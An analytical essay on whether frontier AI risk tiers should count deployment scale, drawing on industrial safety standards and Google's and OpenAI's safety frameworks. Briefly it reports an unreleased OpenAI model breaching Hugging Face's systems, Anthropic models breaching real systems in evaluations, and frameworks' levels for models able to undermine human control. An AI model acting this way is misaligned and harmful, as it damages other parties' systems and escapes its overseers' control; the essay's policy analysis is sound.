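# Exposure and deployment scale in the risk tiers of frontier AI models

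## How industrial safety levels count exposure and demand

Engineers who design safeguards for chemical plants, cars and aircraft decide how reliable each safeguard must be based partly on how often people are exposed to the hazard. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time, sort them into risk tiers by capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards regardless of how many people use the model. Should the tiers also depend on how much a model is used, and if so, in what unit should use be measured?

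Industrial safety levels belong to functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes global standards for electrical technology, set out the general method in IEC 61508. Individual industries then wrote their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Civil aviation developed similar methods separately, starting with the certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

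A few terms recur in all of them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a vessel that can burst or a car that can brake by itself. Severity is the extent of the harm if the hazard leads to an accident. Exposure is how often, or for what share of the time, a person or system is in a situation where a given failure could cause harm. A safety function is an action that a protective system takes to prevent the accident, such as opening a valve when pressure climbs too high. A demand is an event that requires the protective system to act. Exposure and demand are easy to confuse. A technician who spends an hour a day beside the vessel has an exposure of about 4%. If the pressure climbs too high once in ten years, the demand rate on the valve is 0.1 a year, whether or not the technician is in the room.

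### The risk graph and the demand rate

IEC 61508 grades the reliability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4. The standard leaves the method of choosing a level open. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) offers several worked methods as examples, and one of them is the risk graph, a decision tree with four parameters:

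- the consequence, from a minor injury up to many deaths;
- the time people spend in the danger zone;
- the chance that they can avoid the harm once things start to go wrong;
- the rate at which the unwanted event would occur without the safeguard.

An engineer starts from the consequence, takes a branch for each of the other three parameters, and reads off the safety level at the end. Two of the four parameters are frequencies. Time in the danger zone measures exposure, and the rate of the unwanted event is close to a demand rate.

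IEC's graph is an illustration, so each company has to assign numbers to the branches. Wass (2004), in *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511*, describes one way to do this for process plants. The procedure allows a single hazard scenario to kill one person every 100,000 years. It multiplies the rate of the event by 1.0 if people are always present or 0.1 if they seldom are, then by 1.0 if they cannot get out of the way or 0.1 if they can. Dividing the allowed death rate by that product gives the highest failure probability allowed for the safeguard.

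Suppose a vessel would explode once every ten years and nobody present could escape. If people are present a tenth of the time, the unprotected risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1.0, or one death in a hundred years. The safeguard may then fail on one demand in a thousand, which is SIL 2. If people are always present, the safeguard against the same explosion may fail on only one demand in ten thousand, which is SIL 3.

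Behind this arithmetic stands a simple product. Omron, in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, reprints IEC's own account of it. The hazard rate h, meaning the number of accidents per year that get past the safeguard, equals the demand rate d multiplied by the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

h = d × PFD

An engineer who has settled on a tolerable hazard rate can turn this round:

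PFD = tolerable hazard rate / demand rate

Suppose the tolerable accident rate for a plant is one in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. If the safeguard must act once every two years, the demand rate is 0.5 a year and the PFD must be no more than 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band. If it must act only once every twenty years, the demand rate is 0.05 a year and the PFD can be as high as 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. With severity held fixed, the tenfold drop in demand lowers the required level by one.

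| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The formula holds only if the safeguard is adequately independent of the equipment it protects. When one fault, such as a lost power supply, both creates the demand and disables the response, the true hazard rate is higher than the product of the two numbers. Wass found that this problem occurs in practice. Design teams tended to list many features that seemed to prevent an accident, but on inspection some were not independent and the estimated frequencies were too optimistic. Wass reports that without an experienced risk assessor, teams could not realistically estimate demand rates for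 events rarer than those in the band of once every 3 to 33 years. People therefore have to estimate exposure and demand even for a pipe and a valve, and those people have an interest in low numbers.

The levels have another weakness, which matters more for software than for valves. IEC separates random hardware failures, which have measurable rates, from systematic failures such as design errors, whose probability "cannot in general be quantified". Under the standard, an engineer can claim the target figure for systematic failures after following the prescribed design and review methods, so a SIL 3 claim for software is largely a claim about how it was developed.

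### When demands come often

Multiplying demand rate by PFD no longer gives the correct hazard rate when demands come often. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* uses the example of a safeguard that fails dangerously once in 25 years (a rate λ of 0.04 a year) and is tested once a year (a test interval T of 1). A failure can occur at any moment between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The safeguard's PFD, the share of time for which it is dead, is therefore λT/2, or 0.02. With one demand every ten years, the hazard rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one accident in 500 years.

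Now raise the demand rate to 100 a year and leave the safeguard alone. The same formula gives two accidents a year. That is impossible, because an accident needs a failed safeguard and this one fails only once in 25 years. Once it has failed, the next demand arrives within days and causes the accident, and the other demands that would have come before the annual test add nothing to the count. The correct expression for a simple safeguard is

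h = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

where D is the demand rate. For small D it reduces to the familiar product, D × λT/2. For large D the exponential term vanishes and the hazard rate settles at λ, the safeguard's own failure rate.

Under IEC 61508, a safeguard that faces more than one demand a year works in high-demand mode rather than low-demand mode. A third category, continuous mode, covers functions that control the equipment all the time. In high-demand and continuous modes, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, and the calculation does not use the frequency of demands.

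The choice of mode can change the required SIL. In King's example, operators of a drum in an oil and gas plant expected about 22 episodes of excess pressure a year, and the target was one explosion in a million years. If the safeguard failed, three further factors, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.2, determined whether the overpressure led to an explosion. The low-demand formula gives a PFD of 0.0023, which requires SIL 2. The high-demand calculation gives a permitted failure rate of 0.05 a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which requires only SIL 1, so the cheaper safeguard was good enough. King's informal survey of five sets of safety functions in process industries found that between 1% and 10% of the functions worked in high-demand mode.

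More demands therefore do not require ever stricter levels, and past a certain point use is measured in hours of service instead. But a SIL refers to the hours of one safety function in one installation. A thousand plants with the same drum accumulate a thousand times the hours, and the expected number of failures among them grows in proportion, but the SIL of each drum's safeguard does not change.

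### Exposure in cars

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics in production cars. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is QM (quality management), for which ordinary quality processes suffice. IEC 61508 treats the amount of risk reduction separately from the integrity of the system that delivers it. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes, ISO 26262 combines the two in a single letter.

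An analyst determines the letter by listing hazardous events, each a combination of a malfunction and a driving situation, and rating each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects the chance that the driver or someone else involved can avert the harm. Exposure is the probability of the driving situation, and runs from E0 (incredible) through E1 (very low), E2 (low) and E3 (medium) to E4 (high). Each class above E1 represents a probability ten times that of the class below. The analyst rates the car without its planned safety mechanisms, because the ratings are used to determine how good those mechanisms need to be.

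With controllability at C3, the worst class, the standard assigns these levels:

| Severity | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, light or moderate injuries | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, severe injuries, survival probable | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries | A | B | C | D |

Failures in the bottom row are all equally deadly and equally hard to control, but the requirement rises from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, as the situation becomes more common. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that reproduces the table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The shortcut works because each step in exposure or controllability represents a factor of ten, so adding classes roughly multiplies probabilities.

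*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that goes off without a crash as safety level D, failed brake lights as level B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as level A.

Rating exposure takes some judgement. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of language models on this kind of analysis, uses a set of simple rules as a baseline. For exposure, the rules assign E4 to urban roads and highways and E3 to parking, and lower the rating by one class in bad weather or poor visibility. The rules beat 12 of the 18 model configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, but did worse than all 18 on exposure. Evidently, a few fields in a scenario description do not contain enough information about how people drive to rate exposure well.

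Analysts can also lower the exposure rating, deliberately or not, by dividing situations too finely. If an analyst splits "driving on a wet road" into ten equally common sub-situations, each is a tenth as frequent, so its exposure class drops by one and its ASIL falls by a letter, even though cars spend as much time on wet roads as before. ISO warns against this and tells analysts to group similar situations together. Where there is reasonable doubt about a class, they must choose the higher one.

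ISO 26262 bases exposure on the probability that a single vehicle is in the situation. When an analyst estimates it, the "number of vehicles equipped with the item shall not be considered". A note explains that analysts must treat every vehicle as having the part, so that a manufacturer cannot argue for a lower class because only some cars have it. A separate clause repeats the rule for types of trucks and buses.

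The rule is evidently meant to stop manufacturers from under-rating optional equipment, but it also prevents a large fleet from raising the rating. As an invented example, suppose a steering fault has one chance in a hundred million of occurring per hour of driving, in cars that each run 400 hours a year. Ten thousand such cars produce 0.04 faults a year, or one in 25 years. Ten million produce 40 a year. Both fleets have the same exposure class and the same ASIL, although the larger would have a thousand times as many accidents at any fault rate.

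One argument for counting exposure per vehicle is that it protects individuals equally. The risk to any one driver does not depend on how many other people bought the same model, and a rule that relaxed for small numbers would let the maker of a rare sports car fit worse brakes than the maker of a popular hatchback. However, this method does not limit the total risk across all vehicles. Applied to AI, "exposure" in this sense supports an argument about how often a given user meets a dangerous situation, but it does not directly support the claim that a model with more users needs a higher tier.

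Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that carmakers tend to judge hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk; ISO 26262 also has no explicit requirement to quantify the vehicle's net risk. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends summing the risk, but only across the hazards of one system, not across every copy sold.

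Total losses do count after release. According to Koopman and Widen, the US road safety regulator treats a behaviour or design fault as a safety defect if it can associate the fault with a pattern of losses. One recall of a driving automation system followed at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. At the same rate per mile, a fault will show such a pattern sooner in a large fleet than in a small one, so fleet size affects how soon the regulator acts, even though it was not part of the original rating.

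### Fleets and societal risk

Aviation certification accounts for the whole fleet before the first flight. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way, though not the only one, for manufacturers of large airplanes to show that their systems meet the rules. It sorts failures by their effect and sets a maximum frequency for each class, in words and in numbers.

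| Term | Expected occurrence | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Once or more in the life of each airplane | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Minor |
| Remote | Not in the life of each airplane, but perhaps several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | Major |
| Extremely remote | Perhaps a few times in the total life of all airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people |
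| Extremely improbable | Not in the total life of all airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less | Catastrophic: multiple deaths |

The table defines "probable" for a single airplane but "extremely improbable" for all airplanes of a type until the last one retires. Under that wording, a manufacturer that expects to sell ten times as many airplanes has to show a lower chance of failure per airplane to qualify as "extremely improbable".

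The numbers in the third column were derived differently, without considering fleet size. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a rate of one per ten million flight hours for all systems combined. Checking the combined probability of every catastrophic failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

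For a modest fleet, the verbal definition and the numerical limit agree. A thousand airplanes that fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years log 75 million hours, so a failure at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has an expected count of 0.075. With ten thousand airplanes the expected count is 0.75, and the failure is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once. It would then meet the numerical limit but not the definition. The FAA never treats meeting the number as sufficient, and a system that satisfies 10⁻⁹ on paper still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

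Aviation also has a rule in which frequency plays almost no part. Designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. The severity of the outcome alone sets this requirement, which makes it similar in form to a capability threshold. The FAA requires manufacturers to satisfy both this rule and the frequency-based rules for the same airplane.

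Regulators of chemical plants and other major hazards limit the total risk to the public. They use a societal risk criterion, which is a line on a logarithmic graph that plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. An installation is unacceptable if its estimated risks lie above the line. For a single industrial activity, the line used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive passes through accidents that kill at least 50 people once every 5,000 years, as Wass reports. The line has a slope of −1, so accidents that kill at least 500 people, ten times as many, may occur at most once in 50,000 years. The regulator regards risks below a second line, a hundred times lower, as broadly acceptable.

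The ASIL scale does not account for how many people a failure kills. Its top severity class, S3, covers a failure that kills one driver as well as one that kills a busload of passengers.

Societal risk criteria do help determine how strong individual safeguards must be. Wass's calibration aims for the middle of the region between the two lines, at 50 deaths in 50,000 years, which the slope converts to one death in 1,000 years for the whole site. The procedure then assumes that a site has 100 scenarios that could each kill one person, and allots each one death in 100,000 years, the figure in the risk graph above. If the site had only ten such scenarios, each could be allotted ten times as much risk and could use a safeguard one level lower. The Concorde regulators likewise started with a fixed total, one in ten million, and divided it. The divisor in both cases is an assumed round figure of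 100, which Wass justifies only by a belief that it is typical of many sites.

A budget of this kind restrains growth only within the boundary the regulator draws. A company that adds hazards to a plant must tighten the safeguards on all the hazards there, but it gets a second budget if it builds a second plant. Aviation regulators draw the boundary around the type certificate, so two manufacturers with rival aircraft may each use the full allowance. Anyone limiting the expected harm from a chat model must also decide whether to count harm per user, per model or across everything a developer offers, and that choice can change the result more than any refinement of the failure rate.

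## The case for tiers that trigger on capability alone

Google's and OpenAI's published frameworks for frontier models contain no harm budget of this kind, whether per user, per model or per company. Both developers start from what a model can do. If a model falls below every threshold, its developer can release it to ten people or a billion under the same framework. Defenders of this arrangement argue that capability, rather than the number of users, is the right trigger for the harms these frameworks address.

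### What puts a model into a tier

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on "critical capability levels". Google sets each level by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and picking the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added two lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control.

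Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. If the model reaches none of them, Google treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment, reasoning that it lacks the abilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. A later version needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google monitors its models after release, but under this rule a hundredfold rise in users would not by itself require a new assessment.

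OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability creates an unprecedented route. In the biological and chemical category, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices with a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

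The tests are meant to find the worst that a user could get out of the model. OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks. The result doesn't depend on typical use, whereas an ISO 26262 analyst has to consider how often an ordinary car is in the dangerous situation.

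OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each, and every tier describes things a model can do. The top two biological tiers repeat almost word for word the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

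That foundation is due to change. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It was still applying the existing framework two weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the April 2025 text still seems to be in force. OpenAI's leaders have shown no signs of moving away from capability either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

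### Where scale enters

Once a model has reached a threshold, Google assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, and may consider "the scope of the deployment". Google gives the example of a small, private deployment, which may pose substantially less risk than a large or public one. It may also consider how often people have tried to misuse models at that level. If attempts are common, the safeguards have to be stronger. This factor is close to the demand rate in IEC 61508, so Google's framework includes part of the industrial logic, but applies it only to models that have already reached a threshold.

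Google may also skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one limited to a few trusted testers, as long as its governance body would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

The Preparedness Framework has one explicit rule about the scale of deployment. A model that OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment". The rule does not apply to a model rated below High, however heavily OpenAI's own staff use it. OpenAI can also count limits on access as a safeguard, by arguing that the people who receive a dangerous model will not use it to cause severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework is less specific. It commits OpenAI to consider a model's release and distribution strategy when choosing safeguards.

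| Framework | What puts a model into a tier | What the size or form of deployment can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Reaching a critical or tracked capability level | The judgement of residual risk; whether Google must test before a small release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Reaching High or Critical capability | Safeguards against misalignment for models that are High in cybersecurity; restricted access as a safeguard |
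| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Abilities described in three tiers | The choice of safeguards |

These rules suggest that scale can add or ease duties once a model has reached a threshold but cannot put a model into a tier, although a few passages do not quite fit this reading.

The thresholds that are hardest to reconcile with capability-only tiers concern AI research. One of Google's levels applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than historical rates. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement in two ways: by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that one team tried for an afternoon could not meet Google's condition or OpenAI's second test, however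 able it was, so the amount of use inside the company helps decide the tier.

Google relies on this kind of evidence because it expects no other group to try significantly harder than it does to draw out a model's ability in AI research. Its own rate of progress is therefore a fair gauge of the model. With weapons or cyberattacks, outsiders may work harder than Google's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so the tests have to be conservative. In AI research, use of the model is mainly a sign of its ability, but it is still part of the trigger.

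Google's definitions for misuse raise a different difficulty because they refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines the size of a harm with its probability, which depends partly on how many people have access to the model. A model that nobody can reach adds no expected harm from misuse. The level for manipulation depends even more clearly on wide use, since changing one person's beliefs will seldom cause harm on a severe scale. Yet Google specifies no number of users, and appears to assume wide access when it assesses a model's ability.

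The ISO 26262 rule that analysts must ignore how many vehicles carry a part has similar effects. Under Google's wording, the developer of an obscure model faces the same requirements as the developer of a popular one. In both cases, use beyond what the analyst assumed does not raise the class either.

OpenAI also reopens its assessment when deployment conditions change significantly. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and adding major features. These all affect what people can do with a model, not how many people have it. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI could treat a surge in users as such a change, but the new assessment would still measure capability.

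The reading should therefore be amended to say that, under all three frameworks, the number of outside users never puts a model into a tier, but heavy use inside the developer can, though only in the field of AI research.

### Which harms can have a threshold

Thresholds cover only the harms that a developer has chosen to track. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It says that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms. A capability becomes a tracked category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta:

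- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario leads to harm of the size defined above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
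- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once when it occurs, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

A hypothetical example shows how these criteria treat harm from mass use. Suppose 500 million people consult a model about their health, and its mistakes cause one extra death a year for every 100,000 of them. The resulting 5,000 deaths a year would count as severe by number, and the causal path is easy to describe, but the category would still probably fail the other criteria. A capability test could measure how often the model errs, but not how many people act on the errors. OpenAI could say that bad medical advice was already widespread in 2021. The deaths would also be spread over the year, so the company could correct the model after the early ones.

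OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower bar for size. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". A hundred deaths from one attack would qualify, but 5,000 separate deaths from bad advice would not. Even with the lower bar, the single-incident condition excludes harms that accumulate across many users.

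Under its measurability criterion, OpenAI tracks a harm only if capability tests predict it well, so we would expect capability thresholds to suit the harms it tracks. That fit is weak evidence that they would also suit the harms it left out.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's risk categories in April 2025, after deciding that the risk did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations after release. The critic thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

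Whether tiers trigger on capability alone matters for persuasion because its effects depend heavily on reach. A model that shifts the views of one voter in a hundred has little effect if a thousand people use it but may decide an election if a hundred million do, even though its persuasive ability is the same in both cases.

However, OpenAI could have kept the category while using capability tiers. Google keeps a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. Google also accepts that such harm develops more slowly than other kinds and that society can defend itself, but concludes only that expensive security for the model's weights is not worthwhile.

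Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents in the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists it as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. But OpenAI gives it no table of tiers. The company considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing before it, which implies that the risk appears mainly in use.

### Reasons to leave use out of the trigger

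The case for capability tiers is strongest when one person or one theft is enough to cause a catastrophe. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same capabilities whether the model has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Google notes that people with access to the weights may be able to remove the developer's safeguards. It recommends a security level for each critical capability level, and does not list the scope of deployment among its reasons for departing from the recommended level.

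A model may be able to cause harm without having any customers. Axios reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. Tiers based on the number of users would have placed the unreleased OpenAI model at the bottom, although tiers based on another form of scale, the number of copies running at once, might have placed it differently.

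Some arithmetic shows how far the argument about a single misuser goes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in a million would attempt a mass killing if a model made it possible, and that users are independent of one another. With p as that proportion and N as the number of users, the chance that at least one such person has access is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Users | Chance of at least one would-be attacker | Chance that at least one gets past safeguards that stop 999 in 1,000 |
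|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 63% |

Without safeguards, growth from ten million users to a billion makes almost no difference to the chance that at least one attacker has access. This supports treating all broad public releases of a dangerous model alike. With safeguards, the same growth raises the chance that at least one attacker succeeds from 1% to 63%. Google's approach fits this pattern quite well, since Google ignores scope when it assigns the tier but considers scope when it judges the safeguards.

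The argument shows that a small user base should not exempt a dangerous model, but it leaves open whether a very large user base should ever bring a weaker model under stricter rules. Capability can be a sufficient reason for a tier without being the only one. Aircraft designers already work under both kinds of rule, since the FAA bans catastrophic single failures and also limits how often failures may occur.

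Defenders also argue that a developer can test a model's abilities before release, when nobody has used it yet. This advantage over measuring exposure is real but smaller than it sounds. OpenAI treats any one round of capability tests as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw abilities out. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Developers also know something about use in advance. A company that adds a new model to an existing chat service knows how many people used the service the day before, and Google already has to judge the scope of a planned deployment when it assesses residual risk. A rough figure may be enough, since the exposure classes in ISO 26262 are a factor of ten apart, though it is harder to predict what people will use the model for.

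User numbers can also jump overnight, while a model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them. If a tier depended on reach, the developer of a popular product might face new duties within days, long before it could build the safeguards. But Google faces a similar problem with capability, and it sets "alert thresholds" to identify models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A rule about reach could work the same way, with duties applying at 100 million users, say, and preparation beginning at 10 million. A developer can also limit sign-ups if it is not ready, which makes growth easier to control than a capability that emerges unexpectedly in training. The volatility of user numbers therefore matters more for how to design a reach threshold than for whether to have one.

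A more serious objection is that reach means little without an estimate of harm per use, and such estimates are unreliable for catastrophes. As OpenAI points out, safeguards may have to prevent harms that have never occurred, and past deployments can't supply a rate for those. Google concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Wass found a similar problem in process plants, where teams without an expert could not realistically estimate demand rates for rare events. It is also hard to determine whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, but testers can at least set up the task and observe the result.

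Companies that use capability tiers still have to estimate risk, though. Google defines its misuse levels by expected harm, which involves a probability, and both companies must decide whether the residual risk is acceptable before they release a model above a threshold. OpenAI reports that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks. These estimates are used to choose thresholds and decide on release, rather than to assign a model to a tier. Some critics would prefer to state them openly as a risk threshold.

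The objection is also much weaker for harms that are common and individually smaller. Mass use creates large samples, so a developer can estimate a rate of one in 10,000 conversations far more precisely than the chance of a pandemic. Unreliable estimates are therefore a good reason to keep frequency out of the tiers for rare catastrophes, but a poor reason to keep it out of the rules for everyday harm.

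Defenders can reply that separate rules already address everyday harm. Google describes its framework as a complement to wider responsibility practices, which address other risks and may impose stricter measures. OpenAI has usage policies, teams that investigate misuse, and a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI's listed posts included a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, an updated Model Spec and an account of disrupting "false front" operations.

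These policies create different kinds of duty. Unlike terms of service, which mainly restrict customers, a capability threshold restricts the developer. For a tracked category, OpenAI commits to testing each covered model before deployment, submitting the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and holding back a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It also promises to publish the scope of the tests and its reasons for deploying. For persuasion, the same document lists a ban on manipulating political views, safeguards to support the ban, research, and investigations of misuse. It names no level of persuasive ability or observed harm at which OpenAI would delay a release.

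The duties that apply above the thresholds are also flexible. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The company may also lower its required safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune reported that this could extend even to a model with critical risk. Still, a developer that relaxes a stated threshold has to explain the change, and OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion that would require such an explanation. The Frontier Governance Framework narrows this gap only slightly. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it has not yet defined the tiers needed to judge that risk for manipulation.

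## The case for tiers set by estimated risk

Some researchers would start instead from how much harm society is willing to accept. A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that limits how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Under such a rule, two equally capable models can belong in different tiers, because the likelihood depends partly on who uses a model, how often and for what.

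### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, regard a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk, because the risk also depends on how many malicious people can use the model, how skilled and determined they are, and how well society has prepared. In 2024, companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since would-be attackers may have no access to the model. By the same reasoning, a threshold can be too lax if far more people use the model than its developer expected.

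Thresholds written separately for each field may also allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A company cannot easily tell whether its limit on persuasion is as cautious as its limit on autonomy. If it states both in expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can compare them and divide its spending on safety accordingly.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies keep relying mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to support a strict rule. They propose using risk thresholds to set the capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers only have to check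 whether a new model has reached it. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether power plants in general need new requirements.

The threshold this procedure produces depends on an assumed level of use. Suppose a regulator tolerates one successful attack per century, and one user in ten million attempts an attack each year. With ten million users there is one attempt a year, so the model may give an attacker at most a 1% chance of success. With a billion users there are a hundred attempts a year, and the permitted chance falls to 0.01%. A model that just meets the 1% threshold will therefore exceed the accepted risk if its use grows a hundredfold, even if the model itself doesn't change. The developer must either revise the threshold as use grows or base it on the largest plausible use from the start.

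Koessler and colleagues would also let companies use risk estimates directly in release decisions, as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, before releasing the model.

### Which features of a deployment matter

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine features of a deployment that affect its risk, starting with scale. The others are restrictions on use, the range of applications, the model's autonomy, its tools, users' depth of access, monitoring, the model's ability to plan across many users' conversations at once, and changes to the model.

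Deployment scale is measured by the number of end users, agents running at once (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves), calls to the model per day, or applications built on it. The best unit depends on the hazard. Bad advice reaches people through conversations, so users or calls are a natural measure. For an agent that might break into other computers, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face, the number of copies and the hours they run matter more.

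Shevlane and colleagues treat exposure and deployment scale as things a developer can adjust after a worrying test result, not as criteria for deciding which models are dangerous. They suggest classifying a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. They add that even a small, restricted release of a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risk.

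They also define extreme risks as those that would be very large "even relative to the scale of deployment", and they leave out harm from models that do important tasks badly. Both choices exclude most of the harm that grows in proportion to use.

### A formula for expected harm

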